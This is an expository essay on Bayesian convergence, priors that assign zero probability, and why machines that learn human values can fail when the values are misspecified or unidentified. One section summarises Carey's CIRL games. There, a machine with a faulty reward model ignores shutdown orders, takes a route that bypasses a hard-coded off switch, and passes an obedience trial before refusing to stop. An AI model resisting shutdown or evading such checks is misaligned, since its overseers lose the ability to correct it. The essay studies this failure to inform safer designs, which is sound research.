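In the decomposition Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ, Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to P and Qₛ is mutually singular with P. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how nearly the theorem's condition holds. Under Q, the probability is δ that Q merges with P and 1 − δ that the distance between them tends to 1. The distance therefore has probability 0 of settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6 or of fluctuating for ever. The proof treats sampling from Q as a coin toss that selects Qₐ with probability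 δ and Qₛ otherwise. If the toss selects Qₐ, the merging theorem applies. If it selects Qₛ, some event has probability 1 under Qₛ and 0 under P, and no evidence can change either probability.

QuantEcon's broad and narrow learners fit this law. The narrow learner excluded half of the broad learner's range, and the broad learner's δ relative to the narrow learner is one half, the same probability the broad learner gave to merging. Similarly, suppose an engineer builds a machine to learn Ruth's values and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her choices follow some lasting pattern that the machine has excluded. If the machine excludes nothing else that the engineer considers possible, the engineer should give a 95 per cent probability to merging with it and 5 per cent to ending up at a distance of 1.

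"Polarisation" may be too strong for some of these cases. A distance of 1 can arise from a single event, which may be of no practical interest, as the aisle seats show. The law also assumes that the evidence eventually settles every event in question, so it does not cover hidden quantities that the evidence never settles.

Nielsen and Stewart use the law to argue against the view that rational people who share enough evidence must come to agree. They describe their weakening of absolute continuity as mild because it affects only events that no finite amount of evidence can settle, yet it removes the guarantee of agreement. In their view, rationality does not require absolute continuity. A prior can be absolutely continuous only with respect to another prior, and in large spaces of possibilities no single prior leaves open everything that every other prior leaves open. The condition is also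 a poor measure of how much two people disagree. It fails if one gives an event a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it 0.01 and 0.99.

The philosopher John Earman suggested a partial defence: agreeing on which hypotheses get zero probability may be part of what it means to belong to a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this comes close to begging the question, because it makes agreement within such a community true by definition. Earman's defence is even weaker for machines that learn values, because their zeros come from whatever features and formulas an engineer happened to choose, and the people whose values they are learning had no say in that choice.

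Pomatto and colleagues point out that Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem also assumes that probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage did most to popularise the idea of merging, but his axioms for rational belief do not require countable additivity. Under those axioms, two learners, Q and R, can give the same probability to every finite record and still disagree about infinite sequences. A third learner, P, who averages their opinions, gives positive probability to every event that Q does, so absolute continuity holds. But P need not merge with Q, because every finite record supports Q and R equally.

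### The limit of Cromwell's rule

A learner with finitely many hypotheses can obey Cromwell's rule by giving each of them some probability. With an infinite list, the learner can still do this if the weights shrink fast enough, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but not if they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bruno de Finetti's example of a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Any positive probability, repeated for every ticket, would add up to more than 1, so each ticket must have probability zero, although one of them will win. De Finetti took the example as a reason to reject countable additivity.

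When hypotheses form a continuous range, such as a coin's possible chances of heads, any prior must give nearly all of them probability zero, even if it weights them unequally. At most one hypothesis can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and at most n − 1 above 1/n. Every positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so all the hypotheses with positive probability can go on one numbered list. There are too many numbers between 0 and 1 to fit on any such list.

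These zeros are mostly harmless. The broad learner gives probability zero to a chance of exactly 0.65, but gives 0.02 to the range from 0.64 to 0.66 and 0.0002 to the range from 0.6499 to 0.6501. Evidence can raise both probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. The narrow learner, who excluded all chances of one half and above, gives both ranges probability zero, and no evidence can change that. A prior's *support* is the set of hypotheses whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. In continuous models, Cromwell's rule therefore requires the truth to lie in the support, even though the truth itself has probability zero.

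### The dispute over regularity

Philosophers call the stricter demand, that every possible proposition should have positive probability, *regularity*. The main reason for it, which is also the reason behind Cromwell's rule, is that a possible proposition deserves more confidence than a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a betting argument, which John Kemeny and Abner Shimony published separately in 1955. Someone who assigns zero probability to Ruth ever moving to Spain should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays $100 if she does. They cannot gain from this and might lose $100. Ordinary betting arguments in this field involve a guaranteed loss, and critics doubt that a merely possible loss shows irrationality.

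Bayes' rule itself creates zeros. Once a machine has learned that Ruth took the train this morning, it assigns probability zero to her having taken the bus instead. Some defenders of regularity therefore prefer a more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalisation, which lets evidence raise a probability without raising it to 1.

The more serious objection comes from the continuous case. A learner who spreads probability evenly over a coin's possible chances of heads gives probability zero to the proposition that the coin is exactly fair, yet seems reasonable. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed giving such propositions *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The theory of hyperreal numbers makes infinitesimals rigorous.

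Timothy Williamson's 2007 objection uses a fair coin tossed once a second for ever. The event that every toss lands heads needs one more head than the event that every toss after the first lands heads, so it should be half as probable. But both events are endless runs of heads, and they differ only in that one run starts a second later. If they therefore have equal probabilities, those probabilities must be zero, because no positive number, infinitesimal or not, equals half of itself.

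Colin Howson denied that the two events have the same structure. *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019) goes further, claiming that the argument had in effect been refuted long before Williamson published it. *Symmetry Arguments against Regular Probability* defends such arguments against technical objections from Howson and from Benci and colleagues.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, trace the disagreement to the choice of model. If the natural numbers label the tosses, removing the first one leaves a sequence just like the original. They prefer to represent a vast number of tosses by a *hyperfinite* list, which runs from 1 to an infinitely large number H and in many ways behaves like a finite list. Removing a toss then leaves a shorter list, so it is not odd for the two events to have different probabilities.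 They grant that Williamson's description of endless tosses at one-second intervals does not fit such a list, but argue that nothing in the physical world forces anyone to describe a great many tosses in his way.

A similar argument uses a spinner that can stop at any point on a circle. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) starts from one point and keeps turning it by the same irrational number of degrees, which gives infinitely many distinct points. Turning the whole set once more by the same angle gives the same set without its starting point. The two sets must be equally probable if turning a set never changes its probability, but the smaller set must be less probable if every point has positive probability. So no probability that covers all sets of points can meet both conditions. Bottazzi and Katz would give up some of the symmetry, since they do not consider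 invariance under every rotation an essential feature of a physical spinner. Alexander Pruss, whom they criticise, would keep the symmetry and give up regularity. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012), Pruss argues separately against rescuing regularity with infinitesimals, based on the sizes of infinite sets.

Others think the probability values matter less than both sides suppose. According to *Regularity and hyperreal credences* (2014), the whole structure of a probability function can distinguish the possible from the impossible even where both have probability zero, and hyperreals draw distinctions that no one's actual beliefs contain. Several philosophers have proposed ways to rank possible propositions above impossible ones without infinitesimals. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that three of these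 proposals do this correctly, but presents a counterexample to all three.

Replacing a zero prior with an infinitesimal one satisfies regularity, but it does little for a learner who wants the prior to wash out. An infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary number is still infinitesimal. If "exactly fair" starts with infinitesimal odds, and each toss multiplies them by an ordinary likelihood ratio, the odds are still infinitesimal after a billion tosses. Putting ordinary positive probability on the region around the truth does help the learner.

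### Features missing from a reward model

It is easy to check that a prior has no obvious zeros when the hypotheses are in front of you. The more dangerous zeros belong to hypotheses that never made it onto the list. Engineers often write a reward function as a weighted sum of features. For Ruth's journeys it might be

$$r = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{saving}$$

with a broad prior over both weights. Now suppose that Ruth cannot manage stairs, and that what she cares about most is whether a journey is step-free. The complete formula would have a third term, w₃ × step-free. Leaving it out has the same effect as including it and giving probability 1 to w₃ = 0. The engineer has given zero probability to every reward function in which steps matter, without ever writing down a zero or considering the question.

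This zero is a harmful one. Each reward function is a point in a three-dimensional space, with one dimension per weight, and the engineer's prior puts all its probability on a plane through that space. Every reward function off the plane has a neighbourhood with zero probability. The prior can be arbitrarily broad within the plane, so it will seem to rule out little to anyone who examines only the two weights it includes.

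What the machine learns then depends on how the missing feature varies. If the fast trains Ruth has used were all step-free, her choices look like a preference for speed, and the machine will confidently book her an even faster train from a station with two flights of stairs. If step-free journeys are fast half the time and slow half the time, speed does not predict what she chooses. The machine then gives speed a weight near zero and infers that she hardly cares which train she takes and chooses more or less at random, although her choices have been consistent.

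One way to apply Cromwell's rule here is to reserve a little probability for "something else". This catch-all can gain probability only if it assigns a definite probability to the data, and it is not obvious what that should be. Suppose it gives trains and buses an even chance, and starts with a probability of one in a million alongside the speed and thrift hypotheses. If Ruth takes the train half the time, the catch-all overtakes both of them after about 115 choices on average. That would be a useful warning, but we would not learn from it what the machine had missed, and we could not distinguish it from the discovery that Ruth doesn't mind how she travels.

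### Carey's faulty reward functions

Zeros of this kind can also affect how a machine responds to correction. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence about what the person wants. They used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, then asked what happens if the machine's model of the reward contains a mistake.

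In Carey's games, a person recommends an action at each step, and the machine decides whether to take it. The reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ, but the machine has to infer it from the recommendations, and assumes that the person recommends the best action at least 99 per cent of the time. The machine also has a *parameterised reward function*, a formula that gives the reward of each action for each value of θ. The formula is correct in 90 per cent of cases, but in the rest it has a sign error, 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ. The machine's model leaves out the possibility of this error.

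| Reward | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, correct formula | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

Under the faulty formula, the risky action scores higher than the safe one for both values of θ, so the machine takes it whatever the person recommends and whatever probabilities it assigns to the values of θ. In the 5 per cent of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the machine loses 50 by doing this. Even if the person always recommends the right action, the average reward is about −1.05.

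When θ is 1, the true reward of the risky action is −50, but the faulty machine assigns positive probability only to rewards of 2 and 54. The truth therefore has zero probability, and the person's objections cannot change that. Under the machine's formula, the risky action is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so the formula can explain a recommendation of the safe action only as a slip. A slip is equally probable for both values of θ, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the recommendation does not change the machine's probabilities for θ.

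Carey then adds an off switch. After the risky action, but before the damage, the person can order the machine to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, but a faulty machine assigns carrying on an expected value of at least 2, so it ignores the order. The average reward remains negative whatever the person does. If Carey hard-codes the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can do much better. The person first recommends the safe action, then orders any machine that disobeys to shut down. A correct machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

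The hard-coded switch fails if the machine can reach the same result by a route that bypasses the point where the person can shut it down, because a faulty machine will take that route. Carey tries two repairs. One is to give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a correct machine also shuts down and does nothing useful. The other is Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference*, which gives the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, this works if the detour slightly reduces the machine's reward and fails if the detour slightly increases it, for example because the machine can use the parts of the switch for something else.

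These are small games with payoffs that Carey chose to make the point, and the 10 per cent error rate is an assumption. They show that the earlier guarantee can fail, and say nothing about how often real systems would have such errors. But the reason for the failure is general. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and a similar one by Smitha Milli and colleagues, assume that the machine's posterior over θ is correct. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same trouble as a sign error. To be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any practical computation. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. (Even a machine with no such errors may stop deferring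 to people once it has learned all it can from them, a separate problem known as fully updated deference.)

Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for faulty models. The machine obeys the person for a trial period and tests how well its model predicts the person's orders. It starts acting on its own judgement if the predictions are accurate, and otherwise keeps obeying permanently. This would catch a machine with the sign error if the trial included enough cases where θ is 1, since the person would keep recommending an action that its model rated as a mistake.

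Carey describes an error that the check would miss. At every step the person chooses between a better action and a worse one, and always chooses the better. The machine's model represents both as one action, which the machine carries out by doing the worse one. During the trial the machine predicts that the person will choose this action, and it is right every time. After the trial, it does the worse action at every step. If the better action was to shut down, the machine will never obey an order to stop, even though it passed the check perfectly.

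## Why the convergence guarantee rests on the learner's own prior

Under convergence theorems, a learner will reach the truth "almost surely", which usually means with probability 1 according to the learner's own prior. A machine that has left stairs out of its reward function can therefore be as sure of learning Ruth's values as one that has included them. If the machine gives probability 1 to "Ruth values either speed or thrift", it also gives probability 1 to finding out which. It gives probability zero from the start to the possibility that she values something else and that it will go wrong as a result.

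### Doob's theorem and its two provisos

Doob's theorem of 1949, which covered the coin's bias, applies to hidden quantities in general. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states it for independent observations x₁, x₂ and so on, all from the same distribution P_θ, where θ is the quantity the learner wants to know. The first proviso is that θ must be identifiable, as the coin's bias was. The second is that the theorem covers only the values in some set Θ₁ to which the prior gives probability 1. For every true value θ₁ in that set, and every neighbourhood B of θ₁,

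$$P(\theta \in B \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \to 1 \quad \text{with } P_{\theta_1}\text{-probability } 1.$$

A prior that does this at a particular value is *consistent* there.

In outline, the proof starts with the learner's probability that θ is in B, where B is any set of possible values. This probability is a martingale, so it converges to the probability the learner would give B after seeing the entire infinite record. By the law of large numbers, that record determines how often every kind of observation occurs, and therefore P_θ. Because θ is identifiable, P_θ determines θ, so the limit is 1 if θ is in B and 0 if it is not. This convergence has probability 1 when θ is drawn from the learner's prior. The values at which the learner fails must therefore have a total prior probability of zero, but the proof does not show which values they are.

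That exception can be very large. Liang gives the example of a prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0. A learner with this prior can never discover any other value, yet the theorem holds, because all the other values together have prior probability zero.

Miller replies that this shows only that the theorem is of little use with a badly chosen prior. When θ has finitely many dimensions, an engineer can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions then have zero length, area or volume. Miller concedes that we still can't use the theorem to determine whether any given value is an exception. Other theorems make this possible for many models. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes how Andrew Walker and others, around 1970, added smoothness conditions that guarantee convergence to the true value itself.

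The requirement that all observations come from the same distribution also matters. Even an infinite record could not reliably separate the two hypotheses about noisy measurements whose means differed by 2/m, because the gap shrank too quickly. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives a curve-fitting example in which a theorem like Doob's fails for observations that are independent but not identically distributed. It restores the theorem by adding an assumption about where the measurements are taken. A machine that asks people questions could have the same problem if its questions became less informative too quickly.

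### A prior that leaves the truth open and still misses it

When there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, a prior is consistent at exactly the values in its support. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this is no longer true when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions. In an example Freedman published in 1963, the observations are positive integers and the learner estimates the probability of each. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, but the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

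Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. The 1986 example therefore uses one that a statistician had recommended for the ordinary problem of measuring a quantity with an imperfect instrument. Each measurement is the true value θ plus random noise. The learner knows the noise is symmetric around zero but does not know its distribution. The prior for θ is a standard bell curve. The prior for the noise distribution is a *Dirichlet* prior, a common choice for unknown distributions, made symmetric and centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve.

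Suppose θ is 0, and the noise has its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side. For some noise distributions of this shape, the learner's estimate never settles on 0, although the plain average of the measurements would. With many measurements, the learner's estimate has a probability of nearly one half of being close to some number γ, and nearly one half of being close to −γ.

The Dirichlet prior gives probability 1 to noise distributions in which exact values recur. Real measurements of a continuous quantity are all different, and the learner ends up treating them almost as if the noise were known to follow the Cauchy curve. The weight of each possible θ is then close to

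$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + (x_i - \theta)^2}$$

Diaconis and Freedman explain the failure with a simplified case in which the noise takes only two values, say +2 and −2, equally often. Every measurement is 2 away from the true θ of 0, so it contributes a factor of 1/5 to that value's weight. For θ = √3, half the measurements are close and contribute about 1/1.07 each, while the other half are far away and contribute about 1/14.9. The geometric mean of these factors is 1/4. The wrong value therefore gains on the right one by a factor of 1.25 per measurement, and after a hundred evenly split measurements it has about five billion times the weight. The value −√3 gains just as fast. If 52 of the hundred measurements are +2, the odds are about 38,000 to 1 in favour of +√3 over −√3, but a few more measurements of −2 would reverse them.

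Some readers objected that the true noise distribution is not in the prior's support, since the Dirichlet gives probability 1 to distributions of another kind. Diaconis and Freedman answer that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability, which is all that support requires. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives every particular distribution probability zero, so after any failure someone can find a feature that separates the troublesome distribution from a set of prior probability 1. Such an excuse does not help anyone choose a prior beforehand.

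The failure depends on the noise and the prior. The same prior is consistent if the noise density rises to a single peak and then falls, and some priors are consistent everywhere in Freedman's problem with integers. But Diaconis and Freedman warn that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". A reward function that can take almost any shape is a high-dimensional unknown, so broad support alone is weak reassurance that a machine will learn the right one.

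They offer two ways to judge a prior from outside. The first is a theorem that, under some conditions on the model, a prior is consistent everywhere exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that their own forecasts will merge with those of a learner who has it. This merging is weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The second is a "what if" test, in which someone invents data, computes the posterior and asks whether it is acceptable. For instance, an engineer could simulate the choices of someone who needs step-free journeys and see what Ruth's machine would conclude about that person.

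### Belot's charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that the theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians and make a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers a learner who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones and must say whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic. Any finite stretch of data is compatible with both answers. He calls a prior *open-minded* if, whatever the data so far, some further data would raise the probability of the property to at least one half and other data would lower it below one half.

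For example, a machine predicting whether Ruth will take the train or the bus might give probability one half to her choosing by a fair coin and one half to her repeating some fixed block of journeys for ever. It lists the possible blocks from shortest to longest, with trains first, and gives 90 per cent of the second half to the first pattern, 9 per cent to the second, 0.9 per cent to the third and so on. After ten trains in a row, its probability for a repeating pattern is 0.999. Then she takes a bus. The shortest block that fits is now ten trains and a bus, which is number 1,967 on the list, so the probability of a repeating pattern falls to almost nothing. If she keeps repeating that block, the probability recovers to one half after about 6,500 journeys, but another break in the pattern would make it fall again.

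Some sequences therefore make the machine keep changing its mind for ever. Belot proves that every open-minded prior has such sequences, and that they are "typical" in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding as many journeys as they like to Ruth's record, one of them can always make the machine keep changing its mind for ever, even if the other tries to prevent it. Yet the machine gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it fails.

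Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed at this task. He does not blame them for failing, because every open-minded method fails at it, Bayesian or not. Someone choosing a prior can see that each candidate fails on infinitely many sequences, and that repairing one failure creates others. Yet adopting a prior means adopting its probabilities, which put the chance of failure at zero, even though it would seem sensible to admit that the chosen prior might not work.

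The weakest part of the argument is its notion of typicality. By the same test, it is typical for Ruth's share of trains never to settle down, because one player can, on every turn, add enough trains to push the share above 99 per cent and then enough buses to push it below 1 per cent. Anyone who took "typical" to mean "probable" would have to be sure that Ruth has no long-run habits. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, observes that Belot's critics have mostly attacked assumptions other than open-mindedness. The complaint about certainty does not depend on typicality, because a learner might reasonably want to give some small probability to failure even if failures were rare.

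A broader prior would not remove the difficulty. Belot notes that every prior of the usual kind on such a space gives probability zero to some set that is typical in his sense. The *Solomonoff prior* was meant to be as broad as possible, covering every pattern a computer program could generate. No computer can calculate it exactly, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. The paper concludes that learners can hope to converge only if they share substantive assumptions about the world.

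### The replies of Elga and Huttegger

Adam Elga replies that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity, which the convergence theorems usually assume. For example, a machine might assign probability one half to Ruth never taking the bus. It spreads the other half over the possible days of her first bus ride, as in de Finetti's lottery, so that each particular day has probability zero. A thousand days of trains rule out a thousand of those days, but since they had probability zero, the machine's probability that she will never take the bus is still one half. It will stay there forever if she never does. The machine can calculate this in advance, so it assigns probability one half to never reaching the truth. Elga holds that even such extreme humility is permissible, and that allowing it does not make Bayesianism any more subjective than before.

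*Deceptive Credences* (2021) objects that priors of this kind can be deceptive, and questions whether they should be called "modest" when deception has positive probability. Suppose another machine is sure that Ruth will take the bus one day, and divides its probability equally between two hypotheses. Under the first, the day is a de Finetti lottery, so each day has probability zero. Under the second, day n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Whatever day she chooses, the machine will become certain of the second hypothesis, because only that hypothesis gave the day positive probability. This will happen even if the first hypothesis is true and the machine admitted in advance that it might be misled.

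Simon Huttegger keeps countable additivity and reads the theorems as statements about large but finite amounts of data. A learner can be certain about the infinite limit and still have some doubt at every finite stage. The machine looking for patterns in Ruth's journeys has, by its own calculation, about a 3.6 per cent chance of favouring the wrong answer after five journeys and about a three-in-a-million chance after twenty. This reading makes the certainty less strange, but the figures still come from the machine's own prior, and someone who expected Ruth to behave differently would calculate different ones.

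This reading relies on countable additivity too. With it, a learner who is certain to converge can also set aside a group of sequences with as small a probability as they like and name a stage by which convergence will be nearly complete on all the others. Mathematicians call this *almost-uniform* convergence. Without countable additivity, a learner can be certain to converge but unable to name such a stage. Nielsen proposed in 2021 that two conditions characterise almost-uniform convergence, but *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) shows that they do not.

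Huttegger also points out that the theorems promise nothing about propositions that even an infinite record would leave open. For any proposition A, the general result is

$$P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \to P(A \mid x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

and the right-hand side has to be 0 or 1 only if the infinite record settles whether A is true. For whether Ruth minds having her travel records passed on, both sides equal the prior probability. Belot agrees about such cases. His example is a coin biased two-thirds towards either heads or tails, which may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian who watches the tosses expects to learn the bias and admits that they may never learn the denomination. So the theorems do not require arrogance about values that feedback cannot reveal. They leave room for modesty there because they offer no hope of learning the answer.

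### Convergence as a requirement on priors

Lin turns the usual argument around. Bayesians normally start with rules for priors and derive convergence from them. Lin makes convergence a basic requirement on posteriors and works back to the priors that can satisfy it, an approach he calls *convergentist Bayesianism*. His main example asks whether all ravens are black, and the question of whether Ruth will ever take the bus has the same structure. Let p* be the prior probability that she never will, and pₙ the probability that her first bus ride is on day n. After n days of trains, the probability that she never will is

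$$\frac{p^*}{1 - (p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n)}$$

Lin requires this to approach 1 if she really never takes the bus. That happens only if p* is above zero and p* + p₁ + p₂ + … = 1. The second condition is countable additivity for this problem, derived from convergence instead of assumed. Elga's kind of modesty doesn't meet the second condition, because in the example p* is one half and all the other terms are zero.

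The requirement can be very demanding. Lin cites a 1998 theorem by Diaconis and Freedman about fitting a curve of unknown shape to noisy data, using increasingly complex models, the kth of which divides the range into 2ᵏ steps. Under standard conditions, a prior can meet the convergence requirement only if the probabilities it gives to these models shrink even faster than 1/k!. Lin regards this as a justification for favoring simple explanations, one that neither coherence nor a preference for flat priors can supply.

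Lin defends the convergence requirement against the familiar complaint that the long run is irrelevant because everyone will be dead by then. On Lin's account, the requirement is a judgement about an imagined case in which someone has a huge amount of evidence and ought to be confident of the truth. Bayes' rule connects that person's posterior to the prior they started with, so the judgement limits the priors people can reasonably hold now.

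Lin's requirement is stricter than Doob's guarantee in that the learner must converge in every possible world the background assumptions allow, so nobody can dismiss a failure by giving it probability zero. But someone still has to choose those assumptions. If an engineer assumes that Ruth values either speed or thrift, a machine can satisfy the requirement and never discover that she needs to avoid stairs.

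Lin proposes that a learner should meet the highest standard of convergence achievable in the problem at hand. In some problems a learner can become certain of the exact truth, while in others the best possible result is a high chance of getting close to it. When the data never settle a question, no method can reliably converge on the answer, so the requirement can't include this. It could still include convergence on whatever the data do settle, such as whether Ruth values speed or thrift, if Lin's list of standards included partial success. But it would give no reason to prefer a machine that starts with a probability of 0.01 that she minds sharing her records over one that starts with 0.99, since both learn equally well from her journeys. Asking her directly would create a new problem in Lin's sense, because a problem is partly defined by its possible evidence. If her answers were informative,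 the requirement would then rule out starting at 0 or 1, but it doesn't require anyone to ask.

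## Value dimensions that the data identify weakly or not at all

The choices the machine observed were unrelated to whether Ruth minds sharing her travel records, so its probability that she minds never changed. Most values that feedback doesn't settle are harder to spot. They do affect what people choose, but only in combination with other values or on rare occasions. A learner's estimates of them change as data come in, which is easy to mistake for learning.

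### Splitting a value hypothesis in two

Suppose Ruth cares about speed and quiet. Let *a* be the extra reward she gets from a fast journey over a slow one, and *b* the extra reward from a quiet journey over a noisy one. Every train on her route is fast and quiet, and every bus is slow and noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability that she takes the train depends only on *a* + *b*. If the sum is 1, she takes the train 73 per cent of the time, whether *a* and *b* are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4.

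Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two hypotheses *observationally equivalent* if they give the data the same probability distribution. A quantity is identified if it has the same value under any two equivalent hypotheses. Here *a* + *b* is identified, but *a*, *b* and *a* − *b* are not. The hypotheses with *a* + *b* = 1 form a line in the plane of possible values, and choices between a train and a bus cannot distinguish between points on that line. In other models the equivalent hypotheses are separate points. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) mentions models in which nothing fixes the direction of a scale or the order of some labels, so the posterior contains several equivalent versions of the same answer.

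In many problems we can describe each value hypothesis by a pair (φ, λ). The part φ fixes the probability of every possible piece of feedback, and λ is whatever else we need to know to pin down the person's values. For Ruth, φ is *a* + *b*, and λ can be *a* − *b*. Since the feedback D depends only on φ, p(D | φ, λ) equals p(D | φ). Applying Bayes' rule with φ held fixed gives

$$p(\lambda \mid \varphi, D) = \frac{p(D \mid \varphi, \lambda)\; p(\lambda \mid \varphi)}{p(D \mid \varphi)} = p(\lambda \mid \varphi)$$

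The likelihoods cancel, so a learner who already knew φ would learn nothing about λ from any amount of feedback. The distribution p(λ | φ), which spreads probability within a set of observationally equivalent values, is therefore the *unrevisable part of the prior*.

A learner who doesn't know φ has to average over it:

$$p(\lambda \mid D) = \int p(\lambda \mid \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D)\; d\varphi$$

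The data affect only the second factor. If they eventually concentrate the learner's probability on the true value φ*, and p(λ | φ) varies smoothly with φ, then the learner's opinion about λ tends to p(λ | φ*). The data determine which of the prior's conditional distributions the learner ends up with, but the learner chose all of those distributions before seeing any feedback.

The merging theorem's condition restricts only the learners' priors over φ, so two learners can satisfy it with any conditional distributions for λ.

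### Two learners who agree about every journey

Two machines both have priors in which *a* and *b* are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The speed machine's prior has mean 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, and the quiet machine's prior has these means reversed. Under both priors, the sum *a* + *b* is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 2. The machines therefore assign the same probability to every possible sequence of trains and buses, and their forecasts are identical from the first day.

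If a machine discovers that the sum is *s*, its new estimate of *a* is

$$E[a \mid a + b = s] = \mu_a + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}\,(s - \mu_a - \mu_b)$$

where μ and σ² are the prior means and variances. The term in brackets is the surprise, the amount by which the sum exceeds what the machine expected. Suppose Ruth's choices show that the sum is 1. Neither machine is surprised, so the speed machine ends with estimates of (1, 0) and the quiet machine with (0, 1).

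Now the operator introduces a fast, noisy train and a slow, quiet coach. The train is worth *a* to Ruth and the coach is worth *b*, so the better option depends on the sign of *a* − *b*. The speed machine books the train and the quiet machine books the coach, and each gives its own choice a 76 per cent chance of being the better one. Because the two prior variances are equal, the difference *a* − *b* is independent of the sum, and learning the sum doesn't change either machine's opinion about the difference. The total variation distance between those opinions is 0.52 on the first day and remains so after a billion ordinary journeys. As long as the machines see only choices between the old trains and buses, they will rank the new train and the coach in opposite orders.

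Speed and quiet always go together on the timetable, so the data can't separate their weights, even though the reward formula, *a* × fast + *b* × quiet, gives each its own. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* makes the general point that identification depends on the data as well as the model, so one should not call a model identifiable in the abstract. If Ruth herself chose between the new train and the coach, her choices would depend on *a* − *b*. A hundred such choices would reduce the prior's share in the machines' estimates of *a* − *b* to 2 or 3 per cent.

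### When an unidentified value seems to have been learned

The two machines' estimates did not change because the sum matched their predictions. Suppose instead that the sum is 3. Each machine then raises both estimates by 1, to (2, 1) for the speed machine and (1, 2) for the quiet machine. The variance of each value also falls, from 1 to 1/2. An engineer who watched only the estimate of *a* would see it move and become more certain, which are the usual signs of learning.

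This happens because *a* and *a* + *b* are correlated in the prior. A learner who finds that the total is larger than expected has reason to think that each part is larger too, but how much larger depends on what the prior assumes. With prior variances of 4 for speed and 1 for quiet, the learner would attribute 1.6 of the 2 extra units to speed and 0.4 to quiet. With the variances swapped, it would do the reverse. Choices between a train and a bus could not show which division was right.

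Florens and Simoni describe this effect in terms of likelihoods. Averaging the likelihood over φ, using the prior for φ given λ, gives an integrated likelihood that does depend on λ. The data are then "marginally informative" about λ, although they are uninformative once φ is known. But an integrated likelihood contains part of the prior. In the example of the two machines, the speed machine's prior puts *b* near 0, so a sum of 1 is what it would predict if *a* were 1, and that sum favours *a* = 1 over *a* = 0 by a ratio of 1.65. The same sum favours *a* = 0 by the same ratio for the quiet machine, because its prior puts *b* near 1. The polling experts drew opposite conclusions from the primaries for the same reason.

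*On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) points out that the updated estimate can also be worse than the original guess, even as the sample grows. Suppose Ruth's true values are 0 for speed and 2 for quiet, and a machine starts with estimates of 0 for both and equal variances. Its initial estimate of *a* is exactly right. As it learns from more journeys that the sum is 2, its estimates move towards (1, 1), so its estimate of *a* gets worse. Its estimate of *b* and its forecasts improve, so nothing in the data would reveal the problem.

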